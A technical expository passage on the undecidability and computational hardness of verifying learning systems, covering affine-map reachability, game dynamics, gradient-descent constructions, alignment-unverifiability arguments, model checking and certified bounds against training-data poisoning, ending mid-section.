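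The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. The halting problem, whether a given machine eventually stops on a given input, is undecidable. *Undecidable Problems* (Poonen, 2012) sketches Alan Turing's 1936 proof. If a program could settle every case, we could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program x does not halt on input x. Given its own code as input, H would then halt exactly when it does not halt, which is impossible.

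### A tape stored in two numbers

A piecewise affine map divides its domain into finitely many flat-sided regions and applies x′ = Ax + b in each, with a different A and b for each region. The reachability problem here is to decide whether applying the map repeatedly takes a given starting point to a given target point. This problem is undecidable even with only two real coordinates, because two numbers can encode a Turing machine's entire configuration.

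The trick is to split the tape at the machine's reading head into two stacks of symbols. One holds everything to the left of the head, nearest symbol on top. The other holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right. Bournez (2026), in *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, uses the symbols 1 and 2 and writes a stack d₁, d₂, d₃, … as the number

z = d₁/4 + d₂/16 + d₃/64 + …

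The number z encodes a stack of symbols, each 1 or 2, and is 0 when the stack is empty. Putting a symbol d on top changes z to (z + d)/4, and taking it off changes z to 4z − d. The top symbol is 1 if z lies between 1/4 and 5/12, and 2 if z lies between 1/2 and 2/3. So reading the top symbol takes only a comparison, and changing the stack takes only an affine rule.

The machine also has finitely many internal states, which we can number and add to one of the coordinates. Let x be the state's number plus the left stack, and y the right stack. The instruction "in state 3, on reading 2, write 1, move right and go to state 5" becomes

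x′ = x/4 + 4.5, y′ = 4y − 2

For example, the point (3.25, 0.5625) represents state 3, with 1 on the left and 2, 1 on the right. The rule sends it to (5.3125, 0.25), which represents state 5, with 1, 1 on the left and 1 on the right. Each combination of internal state and top symbols has its own region and its own rule. The machine halts if and only if the point enters a region for the halting state.

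Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that smooth dynamical systems can simulate Turing machines. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) credits the corresponding theorem for two-dimensional piecewise affine maps to Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994). For maps with a single piece, in any dimension, Kannan and Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether applying the map repeatedly takes one given point to another. No one knows whether this problem is decidable for one-dimensional maps with two pieces. Ghahremani and colleagues settled the case in which no two points map to the same point, but *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) still lists the general one-dimensional problem as open.

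All this requires numbers of unlimited precision. Each tape symbol uses two binary digits, so a 32-bit floating-point number, with 24 significant digits, holds at most 12 symbols. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) show in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that rounding to a fixed precision at every step makes the problem decidable, though still very hard. They also point out that nearly all the points in a region encode no machine, which matters because a verifier usually checks a region of starting values. Reachability between regions is also undecidable, but the simplest encodings don't work for every version of that question.

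### Which learners update this way

Gradient descent computes θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its slope and η the step size. In linear regression on fixed data, the loss is quadratic, so the update is a single affine map and Kannan and Lipton's algorithm applies. The update has more pieces if the rule compares numbers, as it does when it clips large gradients or resets parameters that leave an allowed range. Training two layers of a network together multiplies parameters by one another, so the update is no longer piecewise affine.

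Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, gives an example in which the whole joint system is piecewise affine. The agent keeps a table of ratings Q(s, a) for each state and action. When action a in state s earns reward r and leads to s′, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max_b Q(s′, b))

Here α is a fixed learning rate and γ the discount factor. If the environment is deterministic and the agent always takes the action it rates highest, then the choice of action and the maximum both depend on comparisons between table entries, and everything else is affine.

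Belonging to a hard class doesn't make a particular learner hard to verify, however. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, study value iteration, which estimates the best chance of reaching a goal in an MDP by repeatedly updating every state's estimate from those of its successors. One of their examples is

x₁′ = x₂/2 + 1/3, x₂′ = max(x₁/2 + 1/2, x₁/4 + x₂/4 + 1/2)

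This map converges to (4/5, 14/15) from any start, and it never takes (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). If we measure distance by the larger of the two coordinate gaps, the target (1/2, 1/2) is 0.433 from the limit. Starting from (0, 0), the estimates after two steps are (7/12, 17/24), which is 0.225 from the limit, and no later step can increase that distance.

The same argument works in any dimension if the target is not the limit itself and the MDP has no group of states in which an agent could circulate forever. In two dimensions, Varonka and Watanabe can also handle the limit as a target, even though reachability is undecidable for general two-dimensional maps. A learning rule that converges to one known point from every start is therefore much easier to verify than one would expect from its number of pieces. The Q-learner need not have this property, because its own choices determine which entries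 it updates. This does not show that it can simulate a Turing machine, and the form of its update does not settle that question either.

### Learning in games

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, found universal computation in a learning rule that nobody had designed for it. In replicator dynamics, a player holds a probability xᵢ for each action i and adjusts it continuously:

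dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

The matrix A gives the payoff for each pair of actions. The first term in the brackets is the payoff of action i, and the second is the average payoff, so actions with above-average payoffs gain probability. The opponent starts from the same probabilities and learns in the same way, so x is the whole joint state, with nothing hidden or random.

The proof starts from a result about fluid motion. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas had constructed a polynomial vector field on a 17-dimensional sphere, which assigns a velocity to each point of the sphere. The field has degree 58 and simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program. Each input tape corresponds to a starting point and each output to an open region. The path from a starting point enters a region if and only if the machine, given that input, halts with that output. Andrade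 and colleagues turn this field into a game as follows.

1. They extend it to the 18-dimensional space around the sphere, adding xᵢ(1 − |x|²) to the velocity of each coordinate. The squared length then obeys d|x|²/dt = 2|x|²(1 − |x|²), so paths that start away from the origin approach the sphere.
2. They shift the coordinates far enough that all of them stay positive.
3. They apply an earlier theorem that embeds any polynomial field on positive coordinates in replicator dynamics, without approximation. The number of actions depends on how many different terms the polynomials contain.

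The resulting game needs at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, a bound the paper describes as loose. No algorithm can decide, for every starting point and every target region in this game, whether learning ever enters the region.

Andrade and colleagues also say that convergence to an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy, is undecidable in general because it is a special case of reachability. This inference needs more argument, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the target regions in the proof represent tape contents, which need not have anything to do with equilibria.

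The result still shows that a learner can have a proven guarantee about its payoff even when it is undecidable which policies it will reach. Replicator dynamics has bounded regret, meaning that its total payoff never falls more than a constant below that of the best fixed action.

The theorem is weaker for learning rules run in software, which update in discrete steps. The discrete counterpart of replicator dynamics is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff and then rescales. Its path drifts away from the continuous one, and the bound on the accumulated error grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For machines whose outcome is decided within k steps, Andrade and colleagues can choose a step size small enough that the error doesn't affect the result. Their argument doesn't provide such a step size for unlimited runs,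 so they left open whether multiplicative weights can simulate every machine.

That gap was still open in October 2026, when Bournez published the closest result so far. It is hard to close because changing the step size can change what a system does, as with the high-gain controller that works in continuous time but fails with a fixed step. Bournez gives a small example, the field F(z) = 1 − 2z with the update z′ = z + ηF(z). Starting from 0 with a step size of 1, z alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With a step size of 1/2, z reaches 1/2 in one step and stays there. In continuous time, z gradually approaches 1/2.

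For each Turing machine that halts on every input, Bournez constructs a polynomial field that carries out the same computation, both in continuous time and in discrete steps of any size up to 1. The field contains its own clock, and computations that use more memory need a finer encoding. Bournez says that the proof does not cover multiplicative weights or any prescribed game. Because the proof concerns only machines that always halt, it shows that prediction is hard but not that it is undecidable. Discrete learning rules in general don't require a step from continuous to discrete time, since piecewise affine maps are already discrete.

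### Gradient descent that follows a program

Gradient descent can also run a program if the neural network is designed for it. Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, asked whether one can always redesign a network so that it trains well. Given any network and any algorithm that computes good weights for it from the training data, Welper adds parts to the network so that gradient descent reaches exactly those weights, in one step more than a Turing machine needs to run the algorithm.

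Some of the added weights can move only within a simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of a triangle. In the smaller of Welper's two constructions, each corner stands for one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbols it is reading, while other weights store the tape. Near each corner, the loss slopes down most steeply towards the corner that should come next. Training uses Frank–Wolfe steps, which here jump to the corner with the lowest loss predicted from the local slope, so each training step performs one step of the program. The first step copies the training labels into the weights and switches the output to the machine's part of the network. When the machine halts, a last step switches the output back to the original network, which takes its weights from the tape.

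This differs greatly from ordinary training, because no gradient reaches the original network and the design relies on "stop-gradient" operations, which make training treat part of a calculation as constant. Welper's other construction keeps the loss from ever rising, but it needs a corner for every possible content of the tapes. For a machine with 10 internal states and two tapes of 100 cells, the bound on the width of the added layers is then about 1.6 × 10⁶⁵, compared with 440 if the loss may rise (leaving out the units that read the labels). Welper concedes that a network that large could simply store the right answer for every input.

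The theorem assumes a machine that halts within a known amount of tape, so by itself it produces no undecidable question. Welper remarks that the tape could in principle be infinite. Deciding whether training ever stops would then be the halting problem, but the network would need infinitely many weights. The theorem suggests that "the agent learns by gradient descent" is too weak an assumption to prove much from, and that a useful proof will have to use facts about the particular network and loss. It is not evidence that ordinary networks behave like computers while they train.

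### The persistence theorem and its corollary

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a broader claim about systems that rewrite themselves. The paper numbers all programs and treats "safe" as a property of the function a program computes, regardless of its code. That function is undefined on any input for which the program never returns an answer. An update turns each program into another, and if two programs compute the same function before the update, they must compute the same function as each other after it. Rice's theorem (1953) states that every property of the function a program computes is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

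The persistence theorem assumes that the function that is undefined everywhere counts as unsafe, that it is still unsafe after the update, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide which programs keep their status, safe or unsafe, through the update. This is correct by Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status depends only on the function it computes, and the assumptions guarantee that some programs keep their status and others don't.

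Gumbau Mezquita then draws the corollary that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will be safe after the next update, but this doesn't follow. An update that replaces every program with one that never returns an answer meets all three assumptions, yet an algorithm can correctly decide that a program known to be safe will be unsafe after it. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe to begin with, but the corollary takes that as known. The paper's example, meant to show that the assumptions can hold, has the same defect. It defines "safe" as returning an answer on every input, and its update makes the program return nothing except on input 0, so no program is safe afterwards.

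The corollary is also wrong that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose function has stopped changing. Let a program computing f be safe if f(0) = 0, and let the update replace f(0) by f(0) + f(1), leave f(1) alone, and add 1 to the output on every other input. The assumptions hold, since a program with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 5 becomes unsafe. But if a program starts with f(0) = f(1) = 0 and returns an output on some other input, its function changes at every update and it stays safe forever, because f(0) = f(1) = 0 is an invariant of the update.

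A different example does establish the first half of the corollary. Let "safe" mean returning 0 on input 0, and let the update shift the inputs by one, so that the new program does on input y what the old one did on input y + 1. Given any Turing machine M, write this program:

- on input 0, return 0;
- on any other input, run M, and return 0 if M halts.

The program's first line shows that it is safe now. After one update, it runs M on input 0, so it is safe if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could always predict safety after this simple update would solve the halting problem.

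The argument still works if a program that never answers counts as harmless. Suppose "safe" means never returning 1 on input 0, and the program returns 1 when M halts. The program is then safe after the update only if M never halts.

In both versions, the problem is already present before the update in the program's behaviour on input 1, but the original certificate covered only input 0. A proof that the program returns 0 on every input would remain valid after every shift. The example shows that a proof about present behaviour may be too narrow to apply after an update, and that no algorithm can always tell when it is. It does not show that proofs about self-modifying systems always become invalid.

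### Classes of systems and single designs

Undecidability applies to a family of questions. Poonen notes that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. But a family of questions about one fixed system can still be undecidable. Andrade and colleagues construct a game with a fixed payoff matrix, and the undecidable family comes from varying the start and the target. An engineer with one learner, one set of starts and one specification has a single question, which may have an easy proof.

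It may also have no proof. Poonen explains that, under mild conditions, every undecidable family of questions contains infinitely many that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. But designers can reject a design they can't prove safe and choose another, unlike someone who has to judge every program they are given.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, build a proposal on this freedom. They accept that no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI system, and recommend assembling systems from proven parts, using operations that preserve the proved property. This yields infinitely many systems with guarantees. They also want every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. An ordinary feed-forward network always halts, so one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. Running a judging function on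 each output, and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default, takes less computation. An agent that calls such a network in a loop may never halt, so they add a counter, or a parameter that eventually forces a final state. They acknowledge that halting makes safety decidable but doesn't make the system safe, and that someone still has to write the judging function.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that this only moves the difficulty. One fixed finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an enormous amount of computation, but a guarantee covering all finite systems is undecidable. The reply rests on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs the wider guarantee because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. The objection about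 computation is serious. The rest of the reply seems weaker to me, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when the size of the structures has no limit, and a learner with a fixed amount of memory can only reach configurations that fit in it. The theorem would matter for a system that can keep acquiring memory.

In the shifting example, if every program always returns an answer, we can predict safety after the next update by running the current program on input 1. Even then, we can't always predict whether the program will stay safe after all future updates. Take a program that, on input t, runs M for t steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. It always returns an answer, and after t updates it does on input 0 what it now does on input t. It therefore stays safe forever if and only if M never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. Melo and colleagues exclude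 this case by requiring the whole loop to end. For an agent meant to keep learning, that means a fixed limit on the number of updates.

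## The size and complexity of the problem when parameters are finite

The undecidability results above all need something unlimited, such as exact real numbers, a memory that keeps growing, or an endless stream of feedback chosen without observing the state. A real computer stores finitely many bits. Suppose the environment also has finitely many states, and we know the probability of everything that can happen at each step, including the feedback. The learner and environment together then form a finite Markov chain, in which each joint state determines the probabilities of the next. An algorithm can decide whether the learner can reach an unsafe joint state and compute the probability that it does, but the computation may take far too long.

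### Safety probabilities from linear equations

There may be several ways for the joint system to move from z to z′ in one step, and p(z, z′) is the sum of their probabilities. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use the same product of controller and environment in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* to evaluate plans with finitely many internal steps. A learner with finite memory is a controller of this kind, with very many internal steps.

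Let x(z) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe joint state from z. Then:

- x(z) = 1 if z is unsafe;
- x(z) = 0 if no sequence of possible steps leads from z to an unsafe state;
- x(z) = Σ p(z, z′) x(z′) otherwise, summing over all z′.

A search through the possible steps has to find the states with x(z) = 0 before the equations are solved. Otherwise a harmless state that always leads back to itself would contribute only the equation x(z) = x(z), which any number satisfies. With those zeros filled in, the equations have exactly one solution.

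Take a delivery robot with a single parameter, which is either "cautious" or "bold". After each run, the learning rule may change the setting.

| Current setting | Cautious next | Bold next | Job ends safely | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

If c and b are the probabilities of an accident when the robot starts cautious and when it starts bold, then c = 0.8c + 0.1b and b = 0.3c + 0.5b + 0.02. The solution is c = 1/35, about 0.029, and b = 2/35. A robot that starts cautious and learns therefore has an accident with probability 1/35, which differs from the probability for a robot frozen on "cautious" (0) and for one frozen on "bold" (0.1).

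The accuracy of the answer depends on the probabilities in the model and on the solver's settings. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate the model checker Storm on a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. If each face's probability may differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable chance of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. When Volk and colleagues loosened the solver's precision from 0.000001 to 0.1, it returned 0.58 instead of 0.631 for the fair die. Such an underestimate would be dangerous if the number were the probability of an accident.

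### Counting the joint states

A fixed policy settles every choice in an MDP and leaves a Markov chain over the environment's states alone. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this fact. For example, if an agent has four actions on a grid of 16 cells and its policy is frozen, the chain has 16 states.

The agent now learns by Q-learning, with a table that holds an 8-bit rating for each action in each cell. The table has 64 entries, or 512 bits, so there are 2⁵¹² possible tables. The agent can be in any of 16 cells, which makes 2⁵¹⁶ joint states, or about 2 × 10¹⁵⁵.

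There are far fewer policies than tables. If we ignore ties, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest has only 4¹⁶ possible policies, about 4.3 billion. But grouping all the tables that give the same policy loses information that the proof needs. If an agent rates its two best actions at 200 and 199, one disappointing outcome can change its choice. With ratings of 200 and 10, the policy is the same, but one disappointing outcome probably would not change it.

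Many learners store more than a table. An optimiser such as Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. A replay buffer keeps past transitions so the learner can train on them again, and each transition on this grid takes 11 bits (4 for the cell, 2 for the action, 1 for a yes-or-no reward and 4 for the next cell).

| Part of the joint state | Bits |
|---|---|
| Agent's cell | 4 |
| Table of ratings | 512 |
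| Two 8-bit running averages per entry | 1,024 |
| Buffer of 1,000 transitions | 11,000 |
| Place in the buffer to overwrite next | 10 |
| Total | 12,550 |

The number of joint states now has 3,778 digits, mostly because of the buffer. A verifier can treat the learner's random numbers as true coin flips instead of modeling the generator that produces them. Modeling the Mersenne Twister, a common generator, would add nearly 20,000 bits to each state.

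These figures count all possible joint states, and far fewer may be reachable from a given start. Searching forward from that start avoids the unreachable states, but the search can still grow quickly. An agent that may try any of its four actions at each step has 4¹⁷ possible action sequences after 17 steps, about 17 billion, though some of them lead to the same joint state.

### What model checkers can handle

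Storm builds its chains by this kind of forward exploration, and for the fruit game it finds 22,469 states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used much larger chains, with more than 10¹⁰ states (about 2³³). A table learner with that many states could have only four 8-bit entries, enough for two cells and two actions.

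The Bluetooth analysis relied on decision diagrams, which store a set or function as branching tests on the state's bits and share any identical parts. For the fruit game, Storm needs 88 nodes to represent all the states and 946 for 44,954 transitions. The set of rating tables whose first entry is below 100 has more than 2⁵¹⁰ members, but its diagram is tiny because membership depends on only eight bits. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that the protocols suit this method because they are highly regular. The set of tables a learner can reach may be much less regular, because each Q-learning update adds a fraction of one cell's rating to another's, making entries depend on each other in complicated ways.

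Another approach, bisimulation, merges states that behave alike. Two states can merge if they are both safe or both unsafe, and if they have the same probability of moving into each merged group. Merging them does not change the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In the fruit game, bisimulation removes 95% of the states. Removing the same proportion of our 2⁵¹⁶ joint states would leave about 2⁵¹².

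The usual algorithm also has to list the states before it can merge them. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) describes the version in the model checker PRISM, which first groups states by their labels and then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving to the other groups, until no group needs splitting. An array records each state's current group, so 2⁵¹⁶ states would need an array with 2⁵¹⁶ entries.

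A person who understands the learner can sometimes avoid listing every table. If the agent can never return to a certain cell, and the learner has no buffer, the four ratings for that cell no longer affect anything. The person can then treat each group of 2³² tables that differ only in those ratings as a single case.

### Large systems that are easy to predict

A system with a huge number of states can still be easy to analyse. A 512-bit counter that goes up by one at each step has 2⁵¹² states, but it is easy to see that it will eventually show every 512-bit number. So the difficulty of listing every state does not rule out a clever shortcut for learning rules.

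To find out whether one exists, we should measure the work against the length of the system's description, which for the grid learner is a page or two of code. P is the class of problems solvable in time polynomial in the length of the input. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in that length, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE.

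Verifying a finite learner is a problem in PSPACE, meaning that polynomial memory is enough to solve it. If nothing is random, a verifier can simulate the joint system one step at a time, keeping only the current joint state and a count of steps. Once the count passes the number of joint states, some state must have repeated, so nothing new can happen. For the grid learner, this takes about 130 bytes of memory but could take more than 10¹²⁹ years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) shows that polynomial memory is also enough when the steps are random.

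### Training data that runs a circuit

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, proved that no general shortcut exists even for very simple learners, unless P equals PSPACE. Online gradient descent updates the weights after each training example. In their main construction the learner is a support vector machine, a classifier that gives an input x the score w · x, where w is its list of weights. With a step size of 1, every example labelled positive, and no penalty on large weights, the learning rule is very short:

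- if w · x is below 1, add x to w;
- if w · x is above 1, leave w alone.

The learner goes through a fixed list of examples in order, repeatedly. The question is whether a particular weight ever becomes positive.

The proof starts from a problem called C-PATH. An instance consists of a Boolean circuit with n inputs and n outputs, and a target string of n bits. The circuit first runs with every input false, and the output of each run becomes the input to the next. The problem is to decide whether the target ever appears. It is PSPACE-complete because a circuit can perform one step of any computation that fits in n bits.

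Chatziafratis and colleagues store the circuit's bits in the learner's weights. A weight of +1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means that the circuit has not computed the bit yet. Short sequences of examples, called gadgets, operate on these weights. Two examples can reset a weight to 0, whether it is +1 or −1. Both are zero except at that weight's position. The first has −2 there. A weight of −1 gives a score of 2, so nothing changes, while a weight of +1 gives a score of −2 and becomes −1. The weight is now −1 in either case, and the second example, which has 1 at that position, brings it to 0.

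Copying a bit takes five examples. The important one has −4 at the position of the known bit and 2 at the position of the blank one. If the known bit is false, the score is 4 and neither weight changes. If it is true, the score is −4 and both weights change, so the blank weight then depends on the known bit. The remaining four examples restore the original bit and adjust the copy to +1 or −1.

Any circuit can be built from NAND gates, whose output is false only if both inputs are true. The NAND gadget works on two input weights and a blank third weight, as follows.

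| Examples | Both true | One true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (−2, −2, −2) | (−1, −1, −3) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| Reset the first two weights | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The gadget computes NAND using the example (−2, −2, −2), whose score falls below 1 only when both inputs are true. The gadget erases its inputs, so the training list first copies them to spare weights. Each gate therefore takes 17 examples, 10 for the two copies and 7 for the NAND.

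One pass through the whole list has five phases.

1. Set any blank input weights to false. This has an effect only on the first pass.
2. Compute the gates in order, copying each gate's inputs and applying the NAND gadget.
3. Check an extra output bit, which the proof adds to the circuit to show whether the output matches the target. If it does, set a special "flag" weight to +1. If not, leave the flag at 0.
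4. Reset the input weights and copy the circuit's outputs into them.
5. Reset the gate weights to blank.

Each pass runs the circuit once, and the flag turns positive if and only if the target appears. Predicting whether the flag will turn positive is therefore PSPACE-hard, and it is PSPACE-complete if the weights stay bounded and need only polynomially many bits. For a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, the gadgets use about 20,000 examples and 1,103 weights in total, but the flag may take more than 10²⁹ passes to turn positive.

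This problem can be restated as a question about an agent. Suppose the environment presents the examples in order and, after each one, gives the agent an input that is zero except at the flag's position. The agent takes a forbidden action if that input's score is positive. Deciding whether the agent will ever take a forbidden action is PSPACE-hard, even though the environment is deterministic, fully observable and completely known.

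### How far the result extends

The construction also works with other fixed step sizes, with a moderate penalty on large weights, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. It needs a fixed order of examples, so it does not cover learners that shuffle their data on every pass. If the step size shrinks over time, different passes work at different scales and the repeated computation fails. Predicting the result of a single pass is then P-complete, meaning a computer can do it in polynomial time but probably can't do it much faster in parallel.

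Online gradient descent has low regret but, as with replicator dynamics, this does not make its path predictable. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that when large weights are penalised, the best fixed weights in hindsight settle towards a single point, and the learner's own weights get close to it. The learner's small remaining movements still carry out the computation, so a verifier cannot tell from a weight being close to zero whether it will ever be positive.

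With small changes, the same construction makes it hard to tell whether the length of the weight vector ever exceeds a threshold, or whether a full pass leaves the weights unchanged. Other facts about this learner are easy to prove. Checking each gadget shows that every weight stays between −4 and 4 until the flag turns positive, whatever the circuit computes, so a specification that needed only this bound would have a short proof.

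### Least squares and rounding

The construction fails for least squares, the quadratic loss used in linear regression, because each update is an affine function of the parameters. Composing affine functions gives another affine function, but NAND is not affine, so no list of examples can make this learner compute NAND.

Prediction is also much faster than simulation. Suppose the learner goes through 1,000 examples a trillion times. Simulating every update would take 10¹⁵ steps. Chatziafratis and colleagues write each update as a matrix, multiply the matrices to get a single matrix for the whole pass, and raise that to the trillionth power by repeated squaring. This takes fewer than 1,100 matrix multiplications, though exact arithmetic would produce very long numbers.

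This gives the weights at a chosen time. Determining whether a weight *ever* turns positive is harder, because it is a case of determining whether a path ever enters a given half-space. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2020) note in *Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding* that it is still unknown whether an algorithm can decide this for linear systems in general. If a least-squares learner converges to weights where that weight is clearly negative, a finite simulation and a bound on the remaining movement are enough to answer the question.

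Least squares seems to avoid this hardness when the arithmetic is exact, but the argument for that no longer holds on a machine that rounds. Kannan and Lipton's polynomial-time algorithm, which decides whether repeated linear updates take one given point to another, assumes exact arithmetic. Baier and colleagues prove that if the computer rounds after every step, the problem is PSPACE-complete for matrices with no eigenvalue of absolute value 1 and PSPACE-hard for matrices in general. They left open whether the general problem is decidable. Rounding makes the updates nonlinear, which lets them compute logical operations. If x and y are 0 or 1, then rounding (1 + x + y)/3 down gives "x and y", and rounding (1 + x + y)/2 down gives "x or y". Baier and colleagues' proof uses matrices designed for the purpose and doesn't show that least squares can produce them.

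Reachability can remain hard even for systems whose behaviour survives small disturbances, so the difficulty doesn't depend on delicate coincidences. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, shows that suitable robustness assumptions make reachability decidable with polynomial memory, but that under some further reasonable conditions the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

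### Policy iteration in a known environment

The gradient descent proof requires someone to design strange training data, but policy iteration, a planning method that uses no data, can be just as hard to predict. It finds the best policy for a known MDP by repeatedly computing the long-run value of every state under the current policy and switching to better actions. Suppose a state has value 5 under the current policy, and another action there gives an immediate reward of 2 and leads to a state with value 4. That action has an "appeal" of 2 + 4 − 5 = 1. Switching to any action with positive appeal gives a strictly better policy. Since there are finitely many policies, the process must end at an optimal one.

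Dantzig's rule switches to the action with the greatest appeal. It comes from George Dantzig's simplex method for linear programming, which policy iteration closely resembles when it makes one switch at a time. In *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, Fearnley and Savani (2014) proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether policy iteration with this rule, from a given starting policy, will ever switch to a given action.

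The proof constructs an MDP that contains a clock and two copies of a circuit. While one copy computes, the other loads the result into its own inputs, and they switch roles at each tick. The clock is based on an earlier example in which Dantzig's rule takes exponentially many steps, so it can tick 2ⁿ − 1 times. A chain of ordinary policy improvements therefore applies the circuit 2ⁿ times.

Linear programming can find an optimal policy for the same MDP in polynomial time. So if there is just one optimal policy, we can easily predict where policy iteration will end, even though we can't easily predict which actions it will try on the way. If there are several, predicting which one it will reach is also PSPACE-complete. If an agent acts on each policy as it improves, a proof that the final policy is safe doesn't show that the earlier ones are, and neither does the fact that each policy earns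 more reward than the one before.

Making several switches at once does not restore predictability in general. In *The Complexity of All-Switches Strategy Improvement*, Fearnley and Savani (2015) proved similar results for a method that improves every choice it can in each round, for two-player games, including some that discount future rewards. But Ian Post and Yinyu Ye proved that Dantzig's rule finishes in polynomial time on deterministic MDPs with discounting, so a verifier can run the whole process on these MDPs and look at every policy it produces.

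### What rests on P differing from PSPACE

Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different. If they were equal, all the PSPACE-complete problems in this section would have polynomial-time algorithms. Most researchers consider this very unlikely, partly because PSPACE contains NP, so P would also equal NP. Assuming that P differs from PSPACE is therefore weaker than assuming that P differs from NP. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms for these problems but does not imply that the best algorithm takes exponential time.

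Littman and colleagues' results show how the difficulty changes with the length of the run and the source of the experience. The table applies to finite joint systems with a compact description, such as a program. A "limited" run has at most polynomially many steps.

| Source of the experience | Limited run | Unlimited run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with known probabilities | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
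| An adversary who sees the joint state | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible sequences of coin flips lead to a given result. It includes NP and lies within PSPACE. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. No unproved assumption is needed here, because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's 1965 theorem implies that P and EXP differ. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine, for every finite joint system, how likely an adversary who sees everything is to make the learner unsafe. This result covers learning rules of every kind taken together, and it does not show that the problem is as hard for gradient descent alone.

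The problem is easy if the run has a limited number of updates and nothing about it is random or unknown. A verifier can check a million updates on known data by computing those million updates. If each update depends on one unknown yes-or-no answer from a user, a million updates allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different runs, and the verifier has to cover them all without trying them one at a time.

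## Bounding the parameters that training can produce

A verifier can cover many training runs at once by tracking a set of possible parameter values instead of a single value. It starts from the known θ and finds a set that contains every possible result of the first update. It then finds a set that contains every result of applying the second update to any member of the first set, and so on. Each set over-approximates the parameters that training can reach, so if every policy in the last set meets a requirement, every policy that training could have ended with meets it too.

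*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), a method for models that learn by gradient descent, to bound the harm an attacker can do by tampering with some of the training data (data poisoning). *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) added tighter bounds and applied the method to data deletion and privacy. AGT takes a known dataset and allows up to n examples to change. A change can be a limited shift in an example's values, its removal, or its replacement by anything. The starting parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size stay fixed.

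### Pushing a box through an update

In the simplest version, each parameter has its own lower and upper bound, so the set is a box. The verifier starts with a box that contains only the initial θ and does the following for each update.

1. For each example in the batch, bound the network's output over every θ in the box and every allowed version of the example.
2. Bound the example's gradient in the same way, working backwards through the network.
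3. Combine the results into bounds g_L and g_U on the average gradient, allowing for up to n changed examples.
4. Replace each parameter's bounds [θ_L, θ_U] with [θ_L − ηg_U, θ_U − ηg_L], where η is the step size.

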